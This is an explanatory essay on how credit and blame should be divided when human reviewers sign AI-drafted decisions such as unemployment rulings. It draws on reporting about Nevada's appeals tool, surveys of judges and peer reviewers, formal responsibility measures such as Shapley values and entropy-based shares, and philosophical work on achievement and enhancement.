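# Credit and Blame When People Approve AI-Drafted Decisions

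## What approving an AI-drafted decision involves

An AI-drafted decision is one that an AI system writes first, with reasons, and that takes effect only when a person approves it. It settles somebody's case, such as a benefit claim, a lawsuit or a paper submitted to a conference. The person who can approve, change or reject it is the *reviewer*, and the decision and reasons that the system proposes are the *draft*. If the decision turns out well, someone may want to praise or pay the reviewer for it, and if it turns out badly, someone will want to know whose fault it was. Credit and blame are harder to assign than for a decision the reviewer wrote alone, because the reviewer, the system, the company that built it and the office that bought it all contributed to a document with one signature.

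### From the hearing to the signature

Nevada's unemployment appeals process is probably the clearest example. When a worker appeals a failed claim for unemployment benefits, an official called an appeals referee holds a hearing. In the past, the referee then wrote the decision. Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025) describes a newer process that starts with a hearing on Zoom. A Google system compares the transcript with relevant cases and with state and federal law, then recommends a decision to the referee. The system recommends approving, denying or modifying the claim and attaches its analysis, according to Gizmodo's 2024 report on the plan, *Google's AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits*. The referee then checks the findings and the law behind them, and must sign off on the ruling.

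In The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*, officials say that the system can produce a ruling in five minutes, that checking it adds ten to thirty minutes, and that the process takes between ten minutes and several hours without the system. An easy case may well take longer with the system. The system saves time on hard cases, where half an hour of checking replaces hours of reading and writing, and where there is presumably most to get wrong. NASCIO (2025), the association of US states' chief information officers, published an account of the tool that puts the cut in response time at up to 75%.

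At the last step, the referee can edit, reject or approve the draft. Editing means finding something wrong and rewriting it. Rejecting means deciding the case from the beginning, as referees did before the tool. Approving takes just a signature, and it is the only option a person can carry out without reading anything. An opinion column in The Nevada Independent reports that the state is now using the tool. The column compares it with the algorithmic tools that led people to sue two American health insurers, and says doctors there spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each denial.

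How much a referee needs to read to catch a mistake depends on the mistake. Nevada's contract with Google required that state workers judge nine out of ten decisions correct, so they could judge up to one in ten incorrect. When the agency tested the tool on old appeals, it sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law and sometimes failed to gather information from all the documents. The agency's director says both faults are fixed. A referee can catch the first kind of mistake by checking the draft against the statute. The second is harder to catch because a draft that leaves out a document can still read well, and only someone who opens the file will notice the omission.

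Some AI tools help officials without drafting the decision. In *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) describe a system they built with Colorado's labour department. It suggests topics on which an unemployment claim needs more information, then drafts questions to the worker or the employer. The official picks the topics, edits the questions, and decides the claim. In *What Happens If a Judge Used AI to Write the Decision*, the lawyer Lee (2026) reports that Quebec's courts have drawn a similar line for judges, who may use AI to correct or rephrase text they have already written but not to draft the reasons for a judgment. In both places the person still has to reach a conclusion, whereas a reviewer in Nevada starts from one the AI has drafted.

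### How common it is

American federal judges seem to rarely use AI to draft rulings. In December 2025, Jaitley, Linna and colleagues surveyed a random sample of 502 judges for *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (2026) and received 112 replies. More than 60% of respondents had used some AI tool in their work, but only 1.8% said they used AI to draft documents filed in cases, such as orders and opinions, and 2.7% to edit them. Those percentages represent only two and three of the 110 judges who answered that question, too few to support firm conclusions.

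The true figure is probably higher, because several judges did not know whether their staff used AI, and Jaitley and colleagues think judges are more likely to miss such use than to imagine it. One judge who uses AI for first drafts of orders told Bloomberg Government (*Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts*) that interns now come from a generation that learned to write with it. An AI draft can therefore reach a judge through someone else. Two federal judges gave this explanation for the faulty orders they had to withdraw in 2025, according to Minnesota Lawyer (2026).

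The rules of peer review, in which researchers judge each other's papers before publication, often forbid AI drafting, but many reviewers seem to do it anyway. In 2026, the machine-learning conference ICML assigned its peer reviewers to one of two policies. One banned large language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT). The other allowed them for understanding papers and polishing prose, but not for judging a paper or writing the review. In *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026) ran a sample of the reviews through Pangram, a program that classifies text as human-written, AI-generated or mixed. It classified 52.2% of reviews of papers under the ban as human-written, compared with 37.0% under the looser policy.

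The remainder were not necessarily AI drafts, because the looser policy allowed polishing, and Kim and colleagues cite tests in which detectors frequently mistook polished human reviews for machine-written ones. Their anonymous survey is better evidence. In it, 22.5% of the peer reviewers under the ban admitted to using a language model, and 36.5% of those under the looser policy admitted to at least one forbidden use, though forbidden uses included milder things than a full draft, such as asking for a list of a paper's weaknesses. Pangram, the firm behind the detector, classified 21% of reviews at another large conference, ICLR 2026, as AI-generated. The firm sells detection, so it has an interest in the number. Still, when it ran a newer model on peer reviews from 2022, the model never confused a fully human review with a fully AI-generated one.

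### Three questions about one signature

A hypothetical benefits officer works for a state agency that decides claims for unemployment benefits. Every month the agency's AI system sends her 1,000 draft decisions, each with its reasons and a link to the claim file. She didn't choose the system or the number of drafts it sends her. She can approve, edit or reject any draft, and every decision sent out is issued in her name. Most of the drafts are right, but some are wrong, and she catches some of those and misses others.

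One of her drafts refuses benefit to a man on the ground that he quit a warehouse job without good reason. She opens the file, reads his statement and the employer's reply, finds that they support the refusal, and signs. She has no way of knowing that the man also sent a doctor's letter, which the system failed to load into the file. He appeals, the letter turns up, and he wins after nine weeks without money.

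It is hard to see what she deserves blame for, as she looked everywhere a careful officer would have looked. Others can still make her answer for the refusal, because it has her name on it. Her manager can ask her to explain it, and the agency may enter a reversed decision on her record. Whether she feels responsible depends on her. She may lie awake over the nine weeks or blame the computer for losing the letter, but neither reaction changes whether she deserves blame or whether others can make her answer for the refusal.

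Now suppose a colleague signs a similar refusal without opening the file, and the refusal happens to be correct. Nobody appeals or questions her, and she feels fine. But she was careless with a stranger's income, and it seems odd to say she deserves no criticism merely because the draft was right.

People run these questions together partly because the word "responsible" covers all three. ICML told its peer reviewers that they were fully responsible for the content of their reviews, whatever AI tools they used. *Guardrails First* (Murph, 2026) reports that the courts of Washington, D.C. have a policy that forbids staff to delegate decisions to AI and makes each user responsible for checking what it produces. Rules like these establish who has to answer, and they can carry penalties. ICML rejected 497 papers by 398 peer reviewers whom it had caught breaking the ban on language models. But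 such rules cannot establish that a person who checked properly and missed a well-hidden error deserves blame, and they cannot make anyone feel responsible.

*Credit* is recognition that a good result is due to someone, and it can come as praise, pay or reputation. *Blame* means holding someone at fault, either for a bad result or for careless conduct, even if the carelessness does no harm. Both concern what a person deserves, but they need not change together. Some philosophers claim that using AI makes credit harder to earn without changing the standard for blame.

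*Accountability* is the duty to explain a decision to others and face consequences for it. The officer is accountable for the refusal whether or not she did anything wrong. *Liability* is the legal duty to compensate someone or accept a penalty. It can exist without fault, so the law might require the agency to compensate the man for his losses even if nobody there had been careless.

*Felt responsibility* is the reviewer's sense that she is answerable for the decision and its results. *Care* is what she does to find errors. An employer can measure care by the time she spends, the evidence she consults and the errors she catches, though these measures do not always match, since a slow reader may catch nothing. A reviewer who feels more responsible may take more care, but this does not follow from the definitions and needs to be tested by experiment.

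### An older argument about outside help

Philosophers have argued for decades about a related problem in the enhancement debate, which concerns drugs, devices and genetic changes that improve healthy people rather than treat sick ones. Examples include a student who takes a stimulant before an exam and a runner with altered genes. Philosophers ask whether a success achieved with such help is still the person's own, and how much praise it earns. The benefits officer's case raises much the same question, because her correct decisions also come partly from something she did not supply. The cases differ, though, because the student still has to sit the exam, while the officer reviews a decision that has already been drafted.

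### Who has to divide the credit and the blame

The people who assign credit and blame at work see different evidence. An appraiser deciding on a rise or a promotion looks at a year of an officer's output. If the appraiser counts finished decisions, an officer who signs everything looks excellent. An incident investigator looks at a single decision that went wrong, and already knows the outcome when asking what the officer should have noticed.

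The procedures around a reviewer determine which mistakes are noticed. Magesh and colleagues explain that in Colorado, a worker or an employer can appeal an unemployment benefits decision to an administrative law judge, and quality teams audit a random sample of decisions every quarter. Appeals cover only the decisions that someone contests. If a wrong decision suits both sides, or a discouraged claimant accepts it, it will go unnoticed unless the audit catches it.

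Courts decide whether a decision stands and sometimes who must pay, but they may not be free to re-examine everything. In Nevada, a district court cannot substitute its own judgement for the referee's on questions of fact, according to a legal-aid attorney cited in Engadget's *Nevada will use Google AI to process a backlog of unemployment cases*. If the referee misses a factual mistake in the draft, the court may have no power to correct it, so the referee's reading of the file matters more than the word "review" suggests.

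Reviewers also have to divide credit and blame for themselves, and they do it first, when they sign, before anybody knows whether the decision is right. The officer has some evidence that her appraiser and the investigator will usually lack. Unless the software keeps a log, only she knows whether she opened the file.

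## Working out what the reviewer contributed

The benefits officer signs the drafts she has studied and the drafts she has ignored in exactly the same way, so her signature can't show anyone what she contributed. An appraiser or an investigator needs a record, and the agency has to make it while she works. It should cover at least these facts:

- The draft as the system wrote it, kept beside the decision that went out.
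- What the officer saw: the whole claim file or only a summary, and whether the screen showed how confident the system was.
- How much time she had, and which documents she opened.
- Each edit and each rejection, with her reason. The book *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that reviewers also write down a reason when they agree, and that someone audit a sample of those agreements.
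- Whether she could really have rejected the draft.

If the officer has a thousand drafts to review in a month of about 160 working hours, she has 9.6 minutes for each. Nevada's officials estimated that checking a ruling takes ten to thirty minutes. If the log shows that she opened only 300 files, she may have been lazy, or she may have run out of time after checking 300 properly, which would take 150 hours at half an hour each.

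The hardest fact to establish is whether the reviewer was free to reject the draft, because the software shows a reject button either way. If the agency judges her by the number of decisions she finishes, every rejection counts against her. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* treats a reviewer's authority as real only if overriding the system under such a target doesn't hurt her career.

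The EU's data protection law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, but *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) argues that an organisation can add a person who approves the output without meaningful oversight. The EU's AI Act demands more for high-risk systems. According to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), the people overseeing such a system must be able to disregard, override or stop it, and the organisation using it must choose trained staff with enough authority. If the agency narrows the officer's options, it weakens the causal link between her actions and what happens to the claimant. *Don't blame me* (2026) warns that in extreme cases this leaves her as a scapegoat.

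### Two reviewers and the same thousand drafts

Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 drafts are wrong, and that two reviewers each receive the full set. Reviewer A corrects 30 of the wrong drafts but also introduces errors into 10 that were right. That leaves 30 errors, 20 that A missed and 10 that A introduced, so 970 decisions are right and A has reduced the number of errors by 20. Reviewer B approves everything, so 950 decisions are right, but B contributed nothing because the same 950 would have been right without a reviewer.

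An appraiser who saw only the two accuracy rates, 97% and 95%, would think A and B were doing much the same job. Counting edits would be no better, because A's 40 edits would look the same as those of a reviewer who "corrected" 40 drafts that were already right and left the agency with 90 errors. According to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), good oversight should also reduce the risks that people introduce by intervening.

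An auditor can measure A's contribution by examining only the 40 drafts A changed. A improved 30 and spoiled 10, for a net improvement of 20. The other drafts went out as the system wrote them, so they don't affect the figure. The 20 errors A missed matter a good deal in judging whether A was careless, but not in measuring A's contribution. A random audit is a much weaker test. In a sample of 100 decisions from each reviewer, the auditor would expect three errors from A and five from B, but more than a quarter of the time A would look no better than B by chance.

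All of this uses the unreviewed drafts as the baseline. Someone could instead compare A with guesswork, or with how the office worked before it had the system, and A's contribution would be different for each baseline.

### Sharing the gain

The Shapley value divides what a group has gained together by averaging over such comparisons. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953, according to Hart's *Shapley Value* (2008). Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described it as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". To calculate it, one lets the members join in every possible order, notes how much each one adds on arrival, and takes each member's average.

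Suppose a human reviewer and an AI are checking claims with a yes-or-no answer, where guessing is right 50% of the time. The reviewer alone is right 90% of the time, the AI alone 95%, and both together 97%, so together they gain 47 percentage points over guessing. If we count the reviewer's contribution first, she adds 40 points and the AI adds 7. If we count the AI's first, it adds 45 and she adds 2. Averaged over the two orders, she contributes 21 points and the AI 26, which add up to 47.

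The human in this example could be reviewer A, who removes 20 errors per 1,000, which is the same 2 points. So A contributed either 2 points or 21. An agency that already has the system and wants to know what A's checking adds needs the 2-point figure. The 21-point figure is an average that includes the case where A decides first and the system helps afterwards, which never happens in this office. It might suit an agency that could have used either its staff or the system alone and wants to divide the savings between them.

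The Shapley value does worse with B. Suppose B could also decide 90% of cases correctly alone but, given a draft, signs it without reading the files. B and the system together then reach 95%. B adds 40 points when counted before the system and nothing when counted after it, for an average of 20. That is only one point less than A gets, although A reads the files. Shapley's method gives nothing to a member who would add nothing in any order, but B would add 40 points if there were no system, so B receives points for an ability B didn't use.

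The numbers are also hard to get. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) applies Shapley's formula to three AI agents, each working on a separate part of a medical task. Researchers can run software agents in every combination and score the results. But to find out how well the officer decides without drafts, the agency would have to stop giving her drafts for a while or rely on records from before it bought the system.

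### Whether the outcome depended on her

If a panel of three appeal referees refuses a claim 3–0, no single referee makes the difference, since the claim would still fail 2–1 if any one of them switched sides. Yet it would be odd to conclude that none of them was responsible. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame* (2004), dealt with such cases by defining a *degree of responsibility*. It equals 1/(k+1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on this person. Someone who is not a cause of the outcome gets 0. In the 3–0 vote, one colleague would have to switch sides before a given referee's vote became decisive, so k is 1 and each referee gets 1/2. After a 2–1 vote, both referees in the majority get 1. In Chockler and Halpern's example, each voter in an 11–0 victory gets 1/6.

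These degrees can add up to more than 1, so nobody could use them as shares to divide a bonus or a compensation bill. The three referees' degrees add up to 1.5, and those of the six winners in a 6–5 vote add up to 6. Halpern's *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) also notes that they do not behave like probabilities. American courts often don't divide responsibility into shares anyway. Chockler and Halpern cite a principle that one wrongdoer's responsibility does not shrink because another also caused the injury.

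The definition is more useful for comparing procedures. Suppose an agency requires two signatures on every refusal, and both officers sign a bad one. Either could have stopped it, so each has degree 1, and requiring the second signature doesn't lower the first officer's degree. If one signature is enough but both officers sign, each has degree 1/2. A single reviewer who could have stopped a wrong draft has degree 1 every time she lets one through, whether or not she opened the file. That holds for the 20 errors A missed and for the 50 B let through.

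Chockler and Halpern therefore separately define a *degree of blame* as the degree of responsibility a person should have expected, given what she believed before she acted. They imagine a firing squad of ten marksmen. Only one has live bullets, and none of them knows which one. The marksman with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10. By the same reasoning, because one draft in 20 is wrong, B has a degree of blame of 1/20 for each draft B signs without reading, whether or not that draft turns out to be right.

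They add that a court may care less about what a person believed than about what she should have known. If a doctor gives a patient a drug without checking for high blood pressure, a lawyer can argue that the doctor should have checked and should be judged by what the check would have shown. By that standard, B's degree of blame rises towards 1 when the file plainly contradicts the draft. The degree of blame stays low for the officer who refused the warehouse worker, because the doctor's letter was never in the file she read.

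Chockler (2016), in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, reports that degrees of responsibility roughly match how people allocate responsibility. Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave intentions and the alternatives a person had out of both definitions, so neither is a complete account of what people deserve.

### The part of the decision that the draft does not settle

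The engineers Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, thought that 1/(k+1) fitted work with machines poorly. It applies to one known set of actions with one known outcome, whereas someone designing a system wants an average over many uncertain cases. They built a measure on entropy, written H, which is the amount of uncertainty about something. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit and a foregone conclusion has 0. Their formula for the human's share of responsibility is

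H(Z|Y) / H(Z)

where Z is the final decision and Y is everything the machine produced on the way to it. H(Z) is the uncertainty about the decision before anyone knows what the machine recommended, and H(Z|Y) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. If the draft always settles the decision, nothing remains and the human's share is 0. If knowing the draft doesn't help to predict the decision at all, the share is 1.

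B's share is 0. To calculate A's, suppose that half the drafts grant benefit and half refuse it, and that A's 40 changes are reversals spread evenly over both kinds. Then H(Z) is 1 bit and H(Z|Y) is about 0.24 bits, so A's share is 24%. But the reviewer who reversed 40 correct drafts also scores 24%. A reviewer who reversed all 1,000 would score 0, because anyone who had seen the draft could predict her decision. The formula measures how unpredictably a reviewer departs from the drafts, and those departures can help or harm the claimant.

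Douer and Meyer worked through the example of a weapon that separates targets from lookalikes and leaves the decision to fire to a human operator, who they assumed makes the best possible use of the machine's output. Once the machine is more than twice as good as the operator at telling the two apart, the operator's share falls below 20%, and beyond three times it is close to zero. But when a machine three times as sensitive as the operator was set up to weigh the two kinds of mistake very differently from the operator, the operator's share rose from under 10% to between 40% and 50%. An officer who minds wrongful refusals more than overpayments would likewise have reason to depart from the recommendations of a system that her agency had tuned to save money.

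Real people interfered more than they should under the model. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, had 60 students play a factory inspector who accepts or rejects items. Each item appeared as a rectangle, and longer rectangles were more likely to be defective. A red or green light showed the system's classification. The rectangles were harder to tell apart for half the students, and every student worked with both a weak and an accurate system.

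| Student's ability | System's ability | Best share for the student | Share the student took |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Weak | 69% | 77% |
| Weak | Accurate | 12% | 46% |
| Accurate | Weak | 87% | 85% |
| Accurate | Accurate | 47% | 60% |

The weak students with the accurate system took almost four times the share they should have, and would have done better by ignoring the rectangles and following the light. A second experiment, with 30 students, had nearly the same result (43% when the best share was 12%). Across both experiments, the correlation between the model's predictions and the students' shares was 0.98, though that figure rests on only six averages. A benefits officer may misjudge her own ability even more than the students did, because they learned after every choice whether they had been right and she usually doesn't.

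A measure based on entropy needs many cases, so it can't settle a complaint about one. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) adds two measures for a single past decision. The first compares the person's final belief with what she would have believed from the system's information alone and from her own alone. The closer her final belief is to the one based on the system's information, the smaller her share of responsibility. The second measures how reasonable her action was, given what she knew. It equals 1 for the best available option and falls as the choice gets worse.

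The officer who refused the warehouse worker read the evidence herself and reached the same view as the system, so her share on the first measure is one half. She scores 1 for reasonableness. Her colleague who signed without opening the file gets a share of 0 but may well score 1 for reasonableness too, because when 95% of drafts are right, signing is the best choice for somebody who knows nothing else. To avoid that result, an investigator would have to count opening the file as one of the colleague's options.

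### Good reviewers with low scores

Suppose the agency buys a much better system that gets only one draft in 1,000 wrong. An officer does the job perfectly, reading every file, catching the wrong draft and spoiling none of the others. But she removes only one error, compared with A's 20, and her share under the entropy formula is about 1%, compared with A's 24%. Her Shapley value is still around 20 points, but a colleague with the same ability who signs everything has about the same value. In some months she will find no errors at all, and we cannot tell from any of these figures whether she then deserves praise.

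A reviewer can even lower her own score by doing something useful. If A notices and reports that many of the wrong drafts cite the same repealed rule, the vendor may fix the fault. A then has fewer errors to catch the next month, and her contribution appears to shrink. *From Formulation to Articulation* (2026) describes the same interdependence in mathematics, where how a person restates a problem may enable the AI to prove a step, which in turn enables the rest of the person's proof. It advises authors to describe what the people and the AI each did, and argues that a percentage has no stable meaning unless they specify what it measures.

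Recent attempts to measure contributions to writing have met similar trouble. *Likelihood Is Not Authorship* (2026) examines a score based on how much a person's input helps a language model predict the final text. The score gives too much weight to rare strings that anyone could copy, so an officer might score well by pasting in a long claim number. *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (2026) presents CoTrace, a tool that traces contributions through the whole exchange between a person and an AI. It can distinguish a student who typed every word of an essay around the AI's thesis from one who set every goal and had the AI only type it up. A reviewer's exchange with the system is usually much shorter, and if she thinks hard and then clicks "approve", there is almost nothing to trace.

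Another approach is to estimate what a reviewer could add before she starts. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) offers a way to calculate an upper limit on the value of the information available in an AI-assisted decision, regardless of how well the person uses it. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) shows that what an AI adds depends on how much its information overlaps with what the person already knows. What a reviewer adds should likewise depend on how much her information overlaps with the AI's. An officer who reads only the documents the system has read can catch its mistakes of reasoning, but she would have to telephone the warehouse worker to learn about his doctor's letter. An agency that forbids such calls limits what she can contribute.

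Even a perfect measure of influence would not show how much credit or blame anyone deserves. Ten claimants received wrong decisions because A changed correct drafts, while B introduced no errors. Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, object to existing measures, including those based on the Shapley value, because people who contribute more to a task also tend to receive more of the blame. They propose an alternative for systems that decide easy cases alone and flag uncertain ones for a person. If a person working alone would have avoided the error, responsibility falls on the AI and on whoever designed the flagging. If a person working alone would have made the same error and the AI had flagged the case, responsibility falls on the person who decided it. That person may have faced a case that nobody could have got right, so someone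 still has to judge whether she was at fault.

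## Deciding whether a correct decision is the reviewer's achievement

Suppose the benefits officer has sent out three correct decisions. She signed the first draft, which granted a claim, without opening the file. Before signing the second, she read the file, worked out for herself that the claimant qualified, and then saw that the draft also granted the claim. The third draft refused benefit to a school cleaner because the system had added up the cleaner's earnings for the wrong quarter. The officer noticed the error, recalculated the earnings and granted the claim. It would be natural to congratulate her on the third decision and strange to do so on the first, but it is less clear whether she deserves congratulation for the second.

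An *achievement* is a success that a person brings about through their own competence and that, on many accounts, must be difficult. The arguments in the enhancement debate settle fairly quickly whether the first and third approvals are achievements, but the second takes longer.

### The complaint about outside help

*Achievement and Enhancement*, by Forsberg and Skelton, collects several complaints that drugs diminish achievements. Michael Sandel thinks that seventy home runs hit on steroids are a lesser achievement than seventy hit through training, and that as the drug contributes more, "our admiration for the achievement shifts from the player to his pharmacist". The President's Council on Bioethics, an American advisory body, wrote in 2003 that a runner on steroids still does the running but is also "the passive recipient of outside agents". Leon Kass, who chaired the council, objected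 that results which used to take discipline and effort seem less valuable when they come from a drug. Eric Juengst was less concerned with who caused the result than with whether the person had earned it, and he called a success reached by such a short cut a "hollow accomplishment".

None of them was thinking of benefit offices, but someone could make the same complaint about an AI draft:

1. A success is a person's achievement only if it was difficult for her and she competently caused it.
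2. A draft makes a correct decision easy.
3. A draft takes over the causing, so that the system produces the correct decision and the reviewer doesn't.
4. Even if the correct decision still counts as her achievement, it is a hollow one.

If the first claim is true, either the second or the third is enough to deny the officer her achievement. Forsberg and Skelton test the claims about difficulty, causation and value that people make about enhancement. Each claim has a strong form, in which help always destroys the achievement or its value, and a weak form, in which help only reduces one or the other. They reject all the strong forms. They accept that the weak forms are sometimes true, but reply that tutors and running shoes also make success easier, so enhancement poses no unusual threat to achievement.

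That reply is effective against someone who objects specifically to enhancement, but it doesn't help the officer much. Her appraiser is asking how much of a correct decision is hers, not whether AI drafts are worse than tutors, and would ask the same if a colleague had written the draft. So the weak forms still matter to a reviewer, even if AI is no different from other kinds of help.

### Whether it was difficult

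The first claim in the list follows the philosopher Gwen Bradford's account of achievement, which is the fullest available. As Forsberg and Skelton explain, she measures difficulty by the intensity and duration of effort. She counts only effort above a certain intensity, because otherwise rolling a ball gently back and forth for long enough would be more difficult than an hour of hard ice hockey. She leaves open exactly how much of this more intense effort an achievement requires.

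On this account, difficulty depends on the person. The violinist Jascha Heifetz could play Paganini's caprices effortlessly, so playing them was not difficult for him and, oddly, not an achievement. Forsberg and Skelton imagine Nigel, an ordinary violinist who takes a drug and then plays them as easily as Heifetz. Nigel has lost an achievement he could have had. But they doubt that most enhancement would be like this. They also imagine Susan, a physics student who takes a drug to help her concentrate but still has to study very hard. Her success is still difficult, so it is still an achievement, though it might have been a greater one without the drug.

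The first approval fails this test on any measure of effort, because signing a draft unread takes only a moment. The second and third are more like Susan's case, since the officer still had to read and reason. How difficult that was depends on the claim and on the officer's experience. An officer with twenty years' experience may see at once that the earnings come from the wrong quarter. On Bradford's account, she then achieves less than a trainee who needed an hour to find the same mistake.

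An agency would probably prefer the officer who sees it at once. Hasko von Kriegstein's account fits that preference better, because he calls a task difficult if an adult of average abilities would probably fail at it. By that measure, both Heifetz's playing and the expert's quick catch are achievements. Sukaina Hirji drops difficulty and asks instead whether the person competently caused the result and tested the limit of a capacity such as reasoning or creativity, which a routine check would rarely do.

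The value of effort by itself is doubtful. Forsberg and Skelton describe Tony, who has a headache and must concentrate harder than usual to write a paper. They don't think the extra effort gives him any reason to refuse a painkiller, though they admit that the case divides people. Bradford replies that we may have no reason to want more pain, unlike more complexity in a mathematical problem, even though both call for effort. Her distinction seems right for office work. Software that spreads a claim file over six screens makes checking more laborious, but nobody would keep it so that officers could achieve more.

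### Whether she caused it

Bradford's second condition is *competent causation*. A person competently causes a result if her actions cause it and, while acting, she has enough justified true beliefs about how they do so. In Forsberg and Skelton's example, Larry fails this condition. He wants to give money effectively but keeps choosing charities that merely make him feel good. Peter slips a drug into Larry's tea, and Larry starts giving to the most effective charities without knowing why. Bill, by contrast, chooses to have a device implanted that helps him resist his prejudices about whom to help. He knows what the device does and still has to work at giving well, so he can competently cause the result.

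The officer who signs drafts without reading them may pass this test. Her signature causes a correct decision to go out, and if she knows that 95% of the drafts are right, she has a justified true belief that signing will probably have that effect. Von Kriegstein's version is even easier to satisfy, because it requires only that she do something that makes the result more likely, and do it for that reason. If she would get 90% of claims right on her own, each claimant has a better chance of a correct decision when she signs every draft.

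On Bradford's account, the first approval fails to be an achievement more because it lacks difficulty than because of any lack of causation. Someone might object that the officer doesn't know why this particular claimant qualifies. Bradford does give more weight to general beliefs about how a process works than to scattered facts, but an officer could know the system thoroughly and still sign its drafts without checking them.

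Sandel and Kass had a simpler idea, that the more the enhancement causes, the less the person does. Forsberg and Skelton find this obscure. If an athlete knows what she is doing, tries hard and brings about the result, they cannot see what it would mean for her enhanced muscles, rather than her, to have caused it. We don't usually separate people from their talents in this way. However, their reply depends on the help having become one of the person's own capacities. A machine wrote the draft before the reviewer saw the claim, so it clearly did part of the work, and on this point the reviewer has a weaker claim to credit than the athlete.

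Forsberg and Skelton's closest case to the reviewer's, which they credit to Bradford, is a swimmer with surgically added fins. The swimmer knows about swimming and the designers know about fins, but perhaps nobody understands how the two combine to produce her speed. Forsberg and Skelton suggest that the new speed is then an achievement of the whole group, not of any single member. A benefits office's correct decisions may be group achievements of this kind, with the system's developers as members of the group.

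Juengst's charge of hollowness is harder to defend. Bradford thinks difficulty and competent causation are valuable because they exercise a person's reason and will, so on her account anything that meets both conditions has some value. The philosopher Simon Keller thinks reaching any goal makes a person better off in one respect. So if the second approval is an achievement, it has some value on either view, though possibly very little.

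### Directions from a stranger

In *The Epistemology of Cognitive Enhancement*, Carter and Pritchard treat an achievement as a success that is primarily creditable to the person's ability, instead of starting from effort. Having the ability and succeeding isn't enough. If a skilled archer shoots well, but a dog snatches the arrow in flight and drops it in the bullseye, the hit is not her achievement. If the dog jumps and just misses the arrow, the hit is her achievement, even though she nearly failed.

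A reviewer can reach a correct decision by luck. Suppose an officer overturns a refusal because she has misread a date, and the refusal happens to be wrong for a different reason. She may be good at her job, but her skill doesn't explain why the decision is correct. If an officer almost skips a page but then reads it and finds the error there, the correct decision is still her achievement, even though she could easily have missed the error.

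Carter and Pritchard also retell a case from the philosopher Jennifer Lackey. A visitor to a strange city asks a passer-by the way to a famous landmark and believes the answer, which is true. The visitor now plausibly knows where the landmark is, but most of the credit belongs to the passer-by. The visitor contributed a little, since he would have noticed if the stranger had seemed drunk or confused. The officer who signs without reading the draft gets her correct decision in much the same way, but she contributes even less than the visitor, who at least listened to the answer.

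The difference between knowing an answer and understanding it also matters here. Carter and Pritchard imagine Lestrade, whose reasoning has been enhanced, perhaps genetically. The police give him ten facts and three suspects, and he works out who the murderer must be. Carter and Pritchard count his understanding as an achievement, although he owes the ability to the enhancement. A colleague who takes Lestrade's word for it knows who did it but, if asked why, can only say that Lestrade told him. An officer who signs a draft unread is in the colleague's position. If the claimant asks why she received that decision, the officer can only point to the draft.

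An officer who reads the draft's reasons but never opens the file falls somewhere between the two. In another of their examples, Ethan comes home to find his house on fire, and a fire officer tells him that faulty wiring caused it. Because he already knows how wiring can start a fire, he understands why his house is burning. An eight-year-old given the same explanation for a school fire might learn only that the wiring caused it. An officer who knows benefits law could likewise understand from the draft alone why a claim succeeds. But she would be trusting the system about the facts, and if it had failed to load a document, the case she understood would differ from the one in the file.

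Carter and Pritchard call a success through ability *weak* if it requires neither great skill nor overcoming a serious obstacle. Raising your arm is normally a weak achievement, but it is a *strong* one if somebody is holding your arm down. Strong achievements are more valuable, so help can make a success less valuable by removing the obstacles, as when a cheat code makes a strategy game almost impossible to lose. Carter and Pritchard contrast this with Moddy, who takes the wakefulness drug modafinil and stays alert long enough to solve a hard mathematical problem. The drug didn't solve it for her, and an unskilled person who took it would have made little progress.

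A draft resembles the cheat code more than the drug, since it supplies an answer. But as long as one draft in 20 is wrong and the wrong ones look like the others, the reviewer still has an obstacle to overcome. The officer found the error in the cleaner's claim by noticing that the dates on the wage slips did not match the quarter stated in the draft, which was otherwise well written. That is probably a strong achievement, whereas catching the wrong claimant's name in the first line would have been a weak one.

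### When the draft was already right

In the second approval, the officer read the file and reached the right answer, but the claimant would have got the same decision if the officer hadn't read it. One can reply that the officer's achievement is the verified judgement, not the draft. Like Lestrade, she drew a true conclusion from the evidence by her own ability, and she can explain it without mentioning the system. The machine reached that conclusion first, but this doesn't undo her reasoning.

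This reply changes which success is in question. Gordon and Dunn (2021), in *Pharmacological Cognitive Enhancement and Cheapened Achievement*, follow the philosopher John Greco in crediting a success to someone's ability when that ability is the most salient part of the explanation for it. The natural explanation of why the cleaner got the right decision begins with the officer. For the second claimant, it begins with the draft, which was already right when the officer received it. So in the second case the officer can take credit for a correct judgement, but not for the correct decision that was issued.

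A reviewer's judgement is her own only if she based it on the file rather than the draft. She may have read the proposed answer before the evidence. If she would have agreed with whatever the draft proposed, reading the file made no difference to her decision. Whether a correct decision is her achievement depends on what she would have done with a wrong draft, and nobody can observe that in a single case where the draft was right.

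We can estimate a reviewer's contribution over many cases. Of the 1,000 drafts in the earlier example, reviewer A approved 940 of the 950 that were right and 20 of the 50 that were wrong. A draft that A approved therefore has about a 98% chance of being right, compared with 95% for an unreviewed draft. Reviewer B approved everything, so B's approval leaves the figure at 95%. A's judgements clearly depend to some extent on what is in the files. But A also approved 40% of the wrong drafts, so it would be rash to assume that A properly verified any particular draft.

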